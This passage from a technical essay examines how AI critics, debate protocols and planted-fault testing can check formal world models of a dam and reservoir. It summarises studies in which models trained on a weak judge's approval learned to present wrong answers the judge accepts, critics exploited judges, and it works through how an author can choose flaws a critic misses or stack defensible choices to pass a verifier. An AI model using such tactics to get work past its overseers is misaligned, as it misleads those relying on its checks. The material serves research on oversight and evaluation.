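meaning that whatever the supplier guarantees is enough for what the receiver assumes. For example, the storm module might guarantee that no flood lasts longer than two days, and the water-level module might assume the same. If someone later adds three-day floods to the storm module and weakens its guarantee accordingly, the check fails, however far apart the modules are. The critic can then examine each component separately, much as Barkallah and colleagues' method checks each part of a proof while taking for granted the results it relies on.

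Circular contracts need more care. If the gate module's contract assumes that the power module works, and vice versa, both modules could fail without either breaking its contract. A common solution is to let each component rely only on what the other has guaranteed up to the previous time step, and to prove separately that both start correctly.

Contracts can catch flaw (c) if the risk module states what it really needs, which is the 1% cap on power failures during severe storms:

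P(F | S) ≤ 0.01

The power module guarantees only that the power is out 0.1% of the time on average. This does not imply the risk module's requirement, which is about the probability of an outage during storms, so the check fails and someone has to find out how often the power is out then. The contract replaces a comparison between distant modules with a question about one of them. But this works only if the risk module's author thinks to specify the probability during storms.

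### Slicing

Slicing removes the parts of a model that cannot affect a given property. A program finds every quantity the property depends on, then every quantity those depend on, and so on. For a property about overflow, the slice would keep the water level, inflow, gate and power supply, and drop the fish ladder and the visitor centre. If 12 of 100 components remain, the critic has 66 pairs of components to consider instead of 4,950. Slicing also removes much of the irrelevant context.

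For a property such as overflow, a correct slice gives the same result as the full model, but it can omit details that would help a critic notice what the model is missing. Suppose the model includes a wind module used only to decide when boats may go out on the reservoir. Nothing in the model connects wind with power, so the slice for overflow leaves the module out. A critic that reads only the slice then misses the passage most likely to remind it that falling trees can cut power. A developer could have one critic review the slice in detail and another check the discarded parts for anything that might affect the property in reality.

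### Assumptions shared by every module

Let I be the assumption that weather does not affect the power supply, and suppose it is in a file of general assumptions that every module uses. The risk module still requires P(F | S) ≤ 0.01, and the power module still guarantees P(F) ≤ 0.001. Under I, the two probabilities are equal, so the check that failed before now passes:

I and P(F) ≤ 0.001 ⇒ P(F | S) ≤ 0.01

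Every contract holds and every interface matches, but none of the checks between modules tests assumption I, because they all take it as given. Similarly, if every module uses daily time steps, the modules can agree with each other and all miss a flood that rises and falls within an afternoon.

The verifier can at least show which shared assumptions matter. A developer can delete them one at a time and rerun the proof. If the proof still passes, the deleted assumption was not needed, at least while the others hold. If it fails, a critic should examine that assumption closely. Testing 15 shared assumptions takes 15 runs, far fewer than the number of pairs of components in a large model. This method only works for assumptions that someone has written down, so the developer would first have to list the ones built into the modelling language, such as independence by default.

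## Models written to survive review

An author can build the same false assumption into every module by mistake. In flaw (d), however, the author chose the range of inflows so that the proof would pass the verifier. An author can also write a model to get past the critic.

How well a critic's measured recall predicts its performance on a new world model depends on how the model's flaws came about:

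- **Independent errors** have nothing to do with what the critic tends to miss. A modeller who types 900 instead of 90 makes an error of this kind.
- **Shared errors** occur when author and critic tend to get the same things wrong, for example because both learned from textbooks that discuss power failures at dams but not debris.
- **Selected errors** are in the model because the critic misses them. With a different critic, the model would contain different flaws.

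Suppose a critic misses 10% of the flaws in a varied test set. If the errors in a new world model are independent of the critic's own, we can expect the critic to miss about 10% of those too. If the author and critic share many errors, the critic might miss 60%, and one with a different background would help. Training or filtering the author against a critic selects for errors that critic misses. A different critic helps catch these, but only until someone trains or filters the author against it too.

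### Errors that author and critic share

AI models often make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) formed ten juries of three from five small language models and had them judge whether answers were correct. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

An author that writes both a program and its specification can also make the same mistake in both. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote security software together with proofs of its correctness. One encryption routine packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest version of the standard but wrong for the larger ones. Every proof passed, and only tests with known answers for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

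In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three AI models written requirements and 903 faulty programs, and asked for formal specifications without saying that the programs were faulty. A faithful specification should make verification fail, because the program doesn't do what the requirement says.

In 185 cases the faulty program passed. The team called a specification weak if it was too loose to expose the bug, and misled if it reproduced the program's wrong behaviour. Suppose a gate must open when the water reaches 48 metres, but the program opens it at 49. A weak specification might only require the gate to open below 50 metres, while a misled one would require it to open at 49.

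| Author of the specification | Misled | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 48 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36 | 33 |

All three models produced misled specifications more often than weak ones, although the difference is small for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These results come from automatic tests, which agreed only moderately with human analysis, but the human analysis of 150 specifications also found more misled ones (48) than weak ones (27).

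A misled specification is harder to detect than a weak one. *DafnyCert* (2026) defines a specification as weak if two programs that satisfy it can return different outputs for the same valid input. A misled specification can pass this test because it may determine every output exactly and still be wrong.

The team also had the models work out the expected behaviour from the requirement before using the program. This raised the number of faithful specifications only from 676 to 680 out of 2,709 attempts. Adding rounds of revision raised it to 799, but the number of misled specifications did not consistently fall. A critic that reads a finished world model could similarly adopt the model's assumptions about the river, and telling it to think about the river first may not prevent this.

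### Selection without intent

Keeping only the models that a critic approves selects for errors the critic misses, even if nobody intends to deceive it. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 drafts of a reservoir model, and a developer keeps those that a critic approves. The task is hard, so 900 of the drafts have a serious flaw. The critic rejects 95% of the flawed drafts and approves 90% of the sound ones, so it approves 45 flawed drafts and 90 sound ones. A third of the approved models are flawed, and asking the same critic to check them again would probably reveal little, because it has already missed their flaws once.

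The research group Arcadia Alignment measured the effect of this kind of filtering on ten programming problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, and a weaker AI judge scored them. As the researchers picked the highest-scoring solution from larger samples, up to 20, the judge's confidence in the chosen solution rose, but that solution was correct less often. On a set of visual puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Whether filtering helps or does harm therefore depends on how well the judge's score tracks correctness.

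Training on a critic's approval can have a stronger effect, because it changes the model that writes the drafts instead of only choosing among them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker AI judge accepted its answers. They used the correct answers only to measure progress. The model's accuracy rose at first and then fell, while its reward kept rising and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model had learned, without being told to, to present wrong answers in ways that the judge accepted.

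A developer who trained an AI this way to write world models would have no correct answers to compare its output with, and would see only the reward rising.

### Why average recall is no protection

Suppose a critic misses 5% of flaws. An author can choose among 50 possible flaws, and whether the critic misses one of them is independent of whether it misses the others. The probability that it misses at least one is

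1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

An author who can find out which flaws the critic misses, or a training process that rewards whatever the critic approves, can therefore usually select a flaw that the critic won't catch. The critic's recall on that flaw is zero, although its average recall is still 95%.

Dependence between the flaws can change this probability a lot:

| How the critic's misses are related | Probability that at least one flaw escapes |
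|---|---|
| It misses each flaw independently | 92% |
| The flaws form ten groups of five, and it misses all or none of each group | 40% |
| It misses all 50 or none | 5% |
| It always misses two or three, but not always the same ones | 100% |

In the second row, the author effectively has only ten chances to get a flaw past the critic, so the probability that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰. But if one flaw escapes, four similar ones escape with it. The last row could describe a critic that has time to check most of the model but never all of it.

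The critic may also miss the same types of flaw every time. Suppose it always catches 19 of 20 equally common types and never catches the other one. Its average recall is 95%, but an author who uses only that type always gets flaws past it. In the earlier formula for expected recall, R = Σ wₖ rₖ, such an author puts all the weight on the type with the lowest recall, so R equals the lowest rₖ.

This calculation assumes that the author can learn what the critic misses. A developer can make that harder by limiting how often an author may submit drafts and by keeping one critic out of training and filtering. Records of rejected drafts also help, because an author who submitted all 50 flaws one at a time would receive about 47 rejections, which should raise suspicion. During training, however, thousands of rejections are routine, so those 47 would not stand out.

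### Debate as a remedy

If authors can adapt to a fixed critic, it makes sense to let the critic adapt too. In AI debate, developers train two AI systems of similar ability to win arguments about an answer in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model.

The judge doesn't have to check the whole answer. The critic attacks one claim, the author defends it with smaller claims, and they continue until they disagree about something the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change, where the debate ends in a dispute over which version of a software library the company uses. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) argues that, in theory, a judge needs to inspect very little of the transcript.

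The original 2018 proposal for debate included a proof that a judge with a modest amount of computing time can get correct answers to any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if solving them takes an enormous amount of time. But the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest critic can always find the flaw in a false argument.

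#### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when people with ordinary abilities debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often produce a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The honest debater could only reply that some step must be wrong. A dishonest critic can say the same about a long, correct argument, so the judge has no good way to tell the two situations apart. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

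In a standard illustration, a quick test shows that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors. An author claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of the claims about ranges is false, but to find out which, they would have to factor the number, and for some numbers nobody knows a feasible way to do that.

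Someone who builds a world model with 100 components could make a similar argument by claiming that none of the 4,950 pairs of components can fail together. A critic might have good reasons to doubt this without knowing which pair can fail, and a pair picked at random would almost certainly not disprove the claim.

#### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to reduce this problem. The author, called the prover, divides its claim into subclaims. The critic, called the estimator, only states how likely each subclaim is to be true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover must then pick a subclaim whose estimate is wrong and state whether the estimate is too high or too low.

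Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. The estimator states that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The prover gains very little, and the estimator never has to find the false subclaim.

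The guarantee has two parts:

- **Completeness:** an honest prover can win against any estimator, provided that it knows the answer to every subclaim and its argument is stable.
- **Soundness:** for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that wins on average and needs only moderately more computing power, even if the prover's argument is obfuscated.

An argument is stable if small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where a lower ρ means a more stable argument. In the paper's example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Overturning that conclusion would require a quarter of the favourable studies to be wrong, so ρ = 4. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects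 an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees. The critic either shows that the author's argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. If the critic shows that the argument is too sensitive, the author loses. If the original claim is false, the critic has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim in each round, and so at least a (1/ρ)ᵈ chance of reaching a false claim after d rounds.

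With ρ = 4 and three rounds, one run has a 1/64 chance of exposing a false claim, so about 190 repetitions would expose it with 95% probability. If every claim has 99 subclaims, covering them all over three rounds would take nearly a million checks. Honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, as all earlier theoretical work on debate does.

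### Whether the assumptions hold for a river

Safety arguments are often unstable. If a proof about the reservoir needs all of its 50 assumptions, an error in any one of them can overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 50. The critic can then do no better than pick an assumption at random. If the rules allow a ρ of at most 10, the author loses the debate even if the reservoir is safe.

Engineers can sometimes make the argument more stable by changing the dam. Suppose the dam has three outlets, each large enough for a severe storm, and the proof needs only one of them to work. If the claim about each outlet is wrong with probability at most ε, the probability that all three are wrong is also at most ε, even if the errors have a common cause, so ρ is 1.

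Omissions are a more serious problem. Li, Xun and colleagues assume that people can easily verify that true subclaims would establish the original claim. But suppose the author argues that the reservoir is safe because the gate is large enough, the power supply works during storms and inflows stay within the stated range. All three subclaims could be true, and debris could still cause an overflow. Checking subclaims at random will not reveal the omission because none of them is false. Barnes and Christiano's rules allow a critic to dispute whether the subclaims support the answer, but the critic still has to think of debris, and the judge has to recognise that it matters.

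A debate must also end with a question the judge can answer. The theory represents human judgement as an oracle that answers small questions, and the proofs assume its answers are correct. But nobody can look up how often severe storms cut the power at this dam, as they could the version of a software library. If the judge wrongly believes that power lines are reliable in storms, the debate will reward an author who relies on that belief.

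If the judge and both debaters admit that they don't know, the protocol errs on the side of caution, because the estimator can assign a low probability to the claim about power lines and the safety argument then fails. That is the right result for a developer who wants to avoid accidents, but it doesn't show whether the critic was right about flaw (c).

### Experiments with debate

Kenton and colleagues trained the same model to play both author and critic. Adding the critic considerably slowed the decline in the reliability of the judge's verdicts. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. When they told the author to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction, probably because solving the problem was the easier way to win.

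The critic also needed a word limit. Without one, it learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses and won almost every debate, whether or not the author was right. In a separate test, the model learned to recognise wrong solutions well when that was its only task, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. Finding a flaw in a world model may therefore not be enough if the critic can't convince the developer that the flaw is real.

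Arcadia Alignment found that adding a critic also removed the harmful effect of filtering on the programming problems, and that optimising the critic made almost no further difference. But Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary tests that a critic that stayed the same during training was no better than no critic. The results probably differ because choosing the best of 20 drafts puts much less pressure on a critic than a whole training run does. Arcadia Alignment's main results cover only 28 questions.

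*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when judges benefit from a critic on programming and logic problems. A critic helped in three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, mainly because judges rejected more wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the answer itself much less often after reading the critic's comments. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first comment, and further rounds added almost nothing.

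These experiments used problems with known answers. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models to carry out prover-estimator debate on questions about long passages of text, and found that the training failed to produce truthful reasoning. The debaters settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou used a model with only about a billion parameters, so the result is little evidence of what stronger models would do, but it shows that a proof about ideal play doesn't guarantee that training will produce it.

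#### Debates about facts

The tests most like a dispute about a river concern facts about the world. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, with one defending a true statement and the other a false one.

Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy didn't improve. Debate clearly helped, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

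*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, where debate raised human accuracy by 6.9% and a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. But *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that rhetoric aimed at people's biases can sway human judges towards one side. The researchers kept only debates in which the rhetoric had already swayed an AI judge, so the study doesn't show how common the problem is, but it suggests that arguments selected because they sway an AI judge can also sway people.

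### Why a world model gives an author room

Someone who writes a reservoir model has to decide which years of flood records to use, how to estimate floods larger than any on record, how long a severe storm lasts and how quickly a crew can repair the gate. Competent engineers could disagree about each of these, so a critic that examines them one at a time may find nothing to reject.

Together, they can decide whether the proof passes. Suppose the true risk of overflow is 0.002 a year, and the author makes five defensible choices that each halve the estimate:

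0.002 / 2⁵ = 0.0000625

This is below the limit of 0.0001, so the proof passes, although the real risk is twenty times the limit. An honest author can end up with the same model by revisiting the assumptions whenever the proof fails and stopping when it passes.

Formal specifications of programs leave similar room for choice. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) compared specifications by Claude with reference versions and attributed the mismatches to authors' choices rather than errors. Of 142 mismatches, 73 concerned which inputs count as valid. The range of inflows in flaw (d) is the same kind of choice.

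### Limiting the author's choices

A supporter of formal world models can reply that developers don't have to accept whatever an author writes. They can demand a justification for every choice, prescribe a template or have several authors compete.

Justifications help if someone can check them, for example because each one cites a flood record or a test of the gate. An explanation alone can make matters worse. In Elasky and colleagues' tests, when no critic was present, explanations made judges more likely to agree with an answer, even when it was wrong. A justification should also state the range of reasonable values, so that the verifier can rerun the proof with every choice at its most cautious value. In the example with five choices, the estimate would return to 0.002 and the proof would fail.

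A template takes some choices away from the author. For example, a regulator could require every reservoir model to use the complete flood record and the same method for estimating extreme floods. Kenton and colleagues found that making the author write its solutions in numbered steps did not stop it from exploiting the judge, but that rule governed only the layout. A template for world models could also specify the content, but any cause of failure missing from the template would then be missing from every model.

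Competition between authors can expose choices that a single author would leave unmentioned, much as comparing independently written models can reveal omissions. But when Kenton and colleagues had the judge compare two solutions instead of assessing one, the author learned to exploit the judge even faster. Developers could avoid relying on a judge's impression by testing rival reservoir models on flood records that none of the authors had seen. An author whose range of inflows stopped too low would lose if those records included a larger flood.

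## Planting faults to measure a critic's recall

To test a critic, a developer can deliberately add a fault to a reservoir model she has good reason to trust and see whether the critic notices. She knows the fault is there because she added it, whereas she usually can't check a critic's objections to a model against the river.

### Where the method comes from

Software engineers have planted faults to measure testing since the early 1970s. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed secretly adding bugs to a program and letting testers search it as usual. The share of planted bugs they found would show roughly how many of the program's own bugs they had missed. Biologists estimate fish populations similarly, by marking some fish, releasing them, and counting how many in a later catch are marked. Engineers call the method fault seeding and the program's own faults native faults.

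Planting faults to measure a critic is similar to mutation testing, which Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward described in 1978. Programmers run their tests on many mutants of a program, which are copies with small deliberate changes. A mutant that makes a test fail is "killed", and one that survives may point to a gap in the tests. The method relies on the assumptions that competent programmers write code that is nearly right and that tests which catch simple faults tend to catch complicated ones too. To measure a critic, a developer has it review the mutants instead of running tests on them.

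### Choosing a model to break

The model can describe an invented dam and reservoir. The tester writes the documents about them and declares those documents true, which settles every factual question about the dam and reservoir in advance.

In the example used here, the operator has installed a backup generator. A severe storm still arrives with a probability of 0.01 a year, and the trusted model gives the gate three possible conditions during such a storm:

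| Condition of the gate | Probability in a severe storm |
|---|---|
| No power | 0.2% |
| Jammed by debris | 5% |
| Working | 94.8% |

The gate fails in 5.2% of severe storms, so the yearly risk of overflow is 0.01 × 0.052 = 0.00052, about five times the limit. The verifier correctly rejects this design.

Even a carefully checked artifact can contain faults. *DafnyCert* re-examined 3,910 specifications from two collections, whose creators had labelled each specification strong or weak (weak ones allow different outputs for the same input). The tool backs its own labels with a proof or a counterexample, and they differed from the original labels in 16.3% of cases. An AI model had labelled one collection, and among its files with a single method, 252 of the 359 "strong" specifications were weak. One of these, for a program that counts the rungs a ladder still needs, required only that the answer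 not be negative. Human annotators did better on the other collection, where 20 of 218 labels differed from the tool's.

A supposedly clean reservoir model may have such faults too, so the tester needs a way to check the critic's unexpected objections before counting them as false alarms.

### Making the mutants

A mutation operator is a rule for making one kind of change. These would suit a reservoir model:

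| Operator | Type of error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change a rate | Commission | Debris jams the gate in 0.5% of severe storms instead of 5% |
| Flip a comparison | Commission | The generator starts only if its fuel is below the minimum |
| Narrow a range | Commission | Inflows stop at 500 cubic metres per second instead of 700 |
| Delete an event | Omission | Debris never jams the gate |
| Delete a variable | Omission | Silt never builds up, so the release rate stays constant |
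| Delete a coupling | Omission | Power failures are equally likely in all weather |
| Delete a precondition | Omission | A crew can reach the hand valve even when the road is flooded |

For example, if the tester removes only the line for debris, the remaining probabilities add up to 95%, and a critic can notice the wrong total without thinking of debris. She therefore also raises the probability of a working gate to 99.8%.

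She must also decide whether to leave the jams in the operator's log, which makes the missing event an internal fault, or remove them from the log too. The test should include both versions and report their results separately, because they measure different abilities.

#### What traces can do to the result

The closest published experiment to such a test comes from chemistry. Castro, Schuchert and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices*, wrote a detailed guide to a model of a device that turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide. AI agents then built the model from the guide. In a separate test, the team planted one error in each of four copies of the guide and gave each copy to Claude Opus 4.8 without mentioning the change:

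| Planted error | Traces of the error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed sign | The guide contradicted itself, and the equations had no solution | Found unaided |
| Wrong units | The guide contradicted itself, and some values were 30 times too high | Found unaided |
| Missing term in a conservation law | The equations broke down, but the guide contained no contradiction that the agent could use | Fixed after a hint |
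| Missing correction for porous material | None in the guide, and the equations solved normally | Never found |

The team had removed the last correction from every statement, example and derived number in the guide. When the agent fitted the model to experimental data, another parameter compensated by ending up 41% below its value in every other build, so the finished model still matched the experiments.

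Four errors with one build each can't establish a recall rate, and the agent's job was to build a model rather than review one. Still, the agent found both errors of commission unaided and neither omission. Contradictions in the text seem to have helped it more than the severity of an error did. But when an early version of the guide gave a formula both with and without the correction for porous material, no agent mentioned the conflict until the researchers asked one to compare two finished models that disagreed.

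### Discarding mutants that don't matter

Some planted changes have no effect. If a reservoir's water level can take any value, it makes no difference whether an alarm sounds "at 48 metres or above" or "above 48 metres", because the chance that the level is exactly 48 metres is zero. Engineers call a model with such a change an equivalent mutant. A critic is right to approve it, but the tester would record a miss. In Mahmud's hardware test, half of the apparent misses were equivalent mutants, which he then removed.

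Equivalent mutants can be very common. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) generated 118,458 mutants of 794 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. One person spent eight hours examining 284 mutants that the verifier had accepted. Of these, 157 were equivalent to the original programs, 77 pointed to weaknesses in the specifications, and 50 remained unclear.

No general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike, so testers look for a witness, a case where the two versions differ. *DafnyCert* does this by running the original and the mutant on up to 200 inputs. For world models, a tester can have the verifier compute a chosen probability in both versions and compare the results. Deleting debris lowers the risk from 0.00052 to 0.00002, so this mutant is not equivalent.

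It also changes the safety verdict, which makes it the kind of fault a critic most needs to catch. The limit is 0.0001, so the verifier rejects the design in the trusted model but accepts it in the mutant.

Whether a fault changes the verdict depends on the rest of the model. Without the generator, the gate would lose power in 20% of severe storms. Deleting debris from the model would then lower the calculated risk from about 0.0024 to 0.002, and the verifier would reject both versions. The tester would have to discard this mutant, or plant the same fault in a model of a safer dam.

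Keeping only mutants that change the verdict also removes faults that matter only in combination. An author can get an unsafe reservoir past the verifier by combining five defensible choices that each halve the estimated risk. If the true risk is 0.002, any one of these choices lowers the estimate only to 0.001, still above the limit. A tester who examined the choices one at a time would discard all five. Some test models should therefore contain several changes at once.

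### Adding clean models

The critic should also review models with no planted fault, so the tester can measure false alarms. In the example, the mutant passes the verifier and the original fails. If this were true throughout the test, a critic could identify the mutants from the verifier's result alone.

The tester therefore needs clean models that pass for good reasons. She can invent a version of the dam with a steel screen upstream of the gate, which reduces jams to 0.5% of severe storms. The yearly risk is then

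0.01 × (0.002 + 0.005) = 0.00007

This is below the limit, and the critic should approve the model.

Matched pairs, which show a critic the same step with and without a planted defect, make it easier to tell whether the critic noticed the defect. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, tested four AI judges this way on 120 planted defects. Half were wrong digits, and half were conceptual, misstating a rule or formula without changing any number. The judges saw the two versions separately and got credit only if they flagged the defective version and not the other. They marked at most about a third of the conceptual defects as errors, or up to 33 of 60 under a looser way of counting. A test that used only altered numbers would not reveal this weakness.

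### Scoring the explanation

A critic might reject the debris mutant because it believes the model's rate of severe storms is too low. The verdict would be right, but a developer who followed the critic's advice would change the wrong part of the model.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that when five AI models correctly judged a program faulty, their explanations described the symptoms correctly in at least 91% of cases. They identified the type of bug in only 38% to 75%, depending on the model and the set of programs. In the reservoir example, a critic should earn full credit only if it identifies the cause ("debris can jam the gate"), not if it just describes the symptom ("the gate fails more often in storms than the model assumes").

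A missing event has no line number, so the tester can instead require the critic to name the event and the component that should include it. A comment such as "The list of failures may be incomplete" should get no credit, because a critic could write it about any model.

Automatic scoring can overstate a critic's recall. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and used a program to match reviewers' comments to the errors. A comment on the right line could count as a match even if it described a different problem, and nobody checked the matches by hand. With only a few dozen reservoir models, a person can read every explanation.

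It also helps to record how many objections the critic raises and where the planted fault comes in the list. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) did this for 24 medical prediction models with planted flaws. The AI auditor could query the models but not look inside them. It audited each model three times and found the flaw in 69 of the 72 audits. In 68 of those 69, it listed the flaw first, in a list that typically had four entries. An engineer with time to check only the first objection would still have found the flaw in nearly every audit.

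### Reporting the uncertainty

If a critic finds 40 of 50 planted faults, its measured recall is 80%. If the results for different faults are independent, the 95% interval is about 67% to 89%.

Results are often not independent. The three audits of each medical model always agreed, so repeating them added no information about how often the auditor would succeed on a new model. Statisticians can adjust for this by calculating an effective sample size:

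n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of results, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. For the medical study, ρ is 1 and m is 3, so the 72 audits count as only 24 independent ones, and the interval for recall is 80% to 99%. Treating all 72 as independent would give about 88% to 99%.

A tester who makes ten mutants of each of five reservoir models has a similar problem. If ρ is 0.2, her 50 results give about as much information as 18 independent results, and the interval for a recall of 80% widens to roughly 57% to 92%. She would learn more from one mutant of each of 50 models, but preparing 50 trusted models would take far more work.

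### Estimating how many faults remain

Mills's method can also be used on a model of unknown quality. Let S be the number of planted faults, s the number of these that the critic finds, and n the number of native faults it finds. The estimated number of native faults is

N = n × S / s

If the critic finds 40 of 50 planted faults and 12 native ones, the estimated total of native faults is 12 × 50/40 = 15, so the critic probably missed about three. An expert or another source of ground truth must first confirm the 12, because false alarms would inflate the estimate.

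The calculation assumes that native faults are as easy to find as planted ones. If the critic finds native faults at only half the planted rate, its recall on them is 40%, and the estimate becomes 12/0.4 = 30, which leaves 18 faults unfound instead of three. The critic's report would be the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell from it which estimate is right.

Estimating each type of fault separately removes part of the problem. Suppose the results break down like this:

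| Type of fault | Planted | Planted faults found | Native faults found | Estimated native faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | 40 | 36 | 9 | 10 |
| Omission | 10 | 4 | 3 | 7.5 |

The estimated total rises from 15 to 17.5. Of the 5.5 faults that remain, 4.5 are omissions, so the developer can look for omissions next. But an estimate based on four detected omissions is very uncertain, and native omissions may still be harder to find than planted ones.

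#### Using two critics

With two critics, we can estimate the total number of native faults without planting any, using a method biologists call capture–recapture. Suppose one critic finds 20 native faults, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second critic has then found half of the first one's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, there are 15/0.5 = 30 in total. The two lists contain 25 different faults, so about five remain.

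Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, as they do when two authors list causes of failure. If the model had another 30 faults that neither critic could find, neither list would change, and the estimate would still be 30.

Song's data show how large the error can be when the true total is known. In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the material in a new session and matched 56 of the 150 planted errors. GPT-5.4 matched 64, and 35 were on both lists. The estimate is

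56 × 64 / 35 ≈ 102

That is about a third too low. It implies that both reviewers missed 17 errors, when they both missed 65. One likely reason is that some types of error were hard for both reviewers to find. Across Song's tests, Claude found 48% of factual errors but only 19% of missing functions. GPT-5.4, which could also see the original request, found 58% of factual errors and 21% of missing functions. These figures depend on Song's generous matching program, and the surviving records of Claude's reviews are not its raw output.

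A developer could use planted faults to check a capture–recapture estimate before relying on it. If the method estimated only two thirds of the planted total, as it did here, she could raise an estimate of 30 native faults to about 44. This correction still assumes that the two critics overlap as much on native faults as on planted ones.

### A fixed program against AI judges

The largest recent study comparing a fixed program with AI judges on planted faults concerns scientific claims. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) describes ARATest, a tool that checks claims in research papers against the papers' own tables. Someone, usually an AI agent, first translates a claim such as "our method beats the baseline on every dataset" into a formal property. An ordinary program then compares the numbers.

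The team planted faults in tables from two papers. One kind of edit swapped the figures for the new method and the baseline. The others changed a figure slightly, or just enough to reverse a comparison. The team kept an edit only if it made a true part of the claim false, which left 553 faults.

ARATest's program and two AI judges received the same property and figures. Both judges used GPT-6 Luna, and one could also call a calculator. To get credit, a judge had to cite a comparison that the planted fault affected:

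| Checker | Faults found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ARATest's fixed program | 553 of 553 | 100% |
| AI judge | 342 of 553 | 62% |
| AI judge with a calculator | 319 of 553 | 58% |

None of the three objected to any of the 19 valid controls. With so few controls, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 15%. The team had made an original without the planted fault for every mutant, but many of these originals already broke another part of the claim and could not serve as controls.

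This also explains many of the judges' misses. In 127 of its 211 misses, the judge without a calculator correctly rejected the claim by pointing to a different violation. If these count as successes, that judge rejected the claim for a valid reason in 85% of cases. Other misses were mistakes, such as accepting 84.75 as at least as good as 84.77. The judges were also inconsistent. Over five attempts, the judge without a calculator gave the same verdict every time on 396 of 504 distinct inputs, and the judge with one did so on 259. The calculator made little difference because the judge rarely called it, and most of its calls exceeded the input length limit.

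The program's perfect score is much less surprising. The team had stated exactly which numbers to compare, and every planted fault changed the result of one of those comparisons. In the medical study, a conventional script also found all 24 planted flaws, using a list of established risk factors. A developer who can state a check precisely, such as "the release rate equals the figure on the data sheet", should therefore give it to a program and keep the AI critic for questions that nobody has formalised.

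Most questions may be of that second sort. Of 243 claims in 33 research projects, ARATest could faithfully translate and connect only 54 to evidence. The choice of tolerance also matters. When He and colleagues let the program ignore differences of up to 0.02, it found only 6 of 24 sampled faults.

The tool has also found faults that nobody planted. One paper stated that a method trained 8.4 times faster than its rival, but its table gave a ratio of 8.66. The paper's authors confirmed the error, and a second paper's authors confirmed a similar one.

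### Testing a specification instead of a critic

Most recent work that combines mutation with formal specifications has a different purpose. Amaral and colleagues change a program, leave its specification alone, and run the verifier. If the broken program still passes, the specification may be too loose. In one example, a program should return every element that two lists share. With the code that collects the elements deleted, the program always returns an empty list, but the verifier still accepts it because the specification only requires every returned element to be in both lists.

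| | Test of a specification | Test of a critic |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester changes | The program or its output | The world model |
| What should detect the change | The verifier, using the specification | The critic |
| What an undetected change suggests | The specification is too loose | The critic has a blind spot |

The specifications in the *MutDafny* study caught 82% of the mutants on average. No reviewer took part, so this percentage doesn't measure a reviewer's recall.

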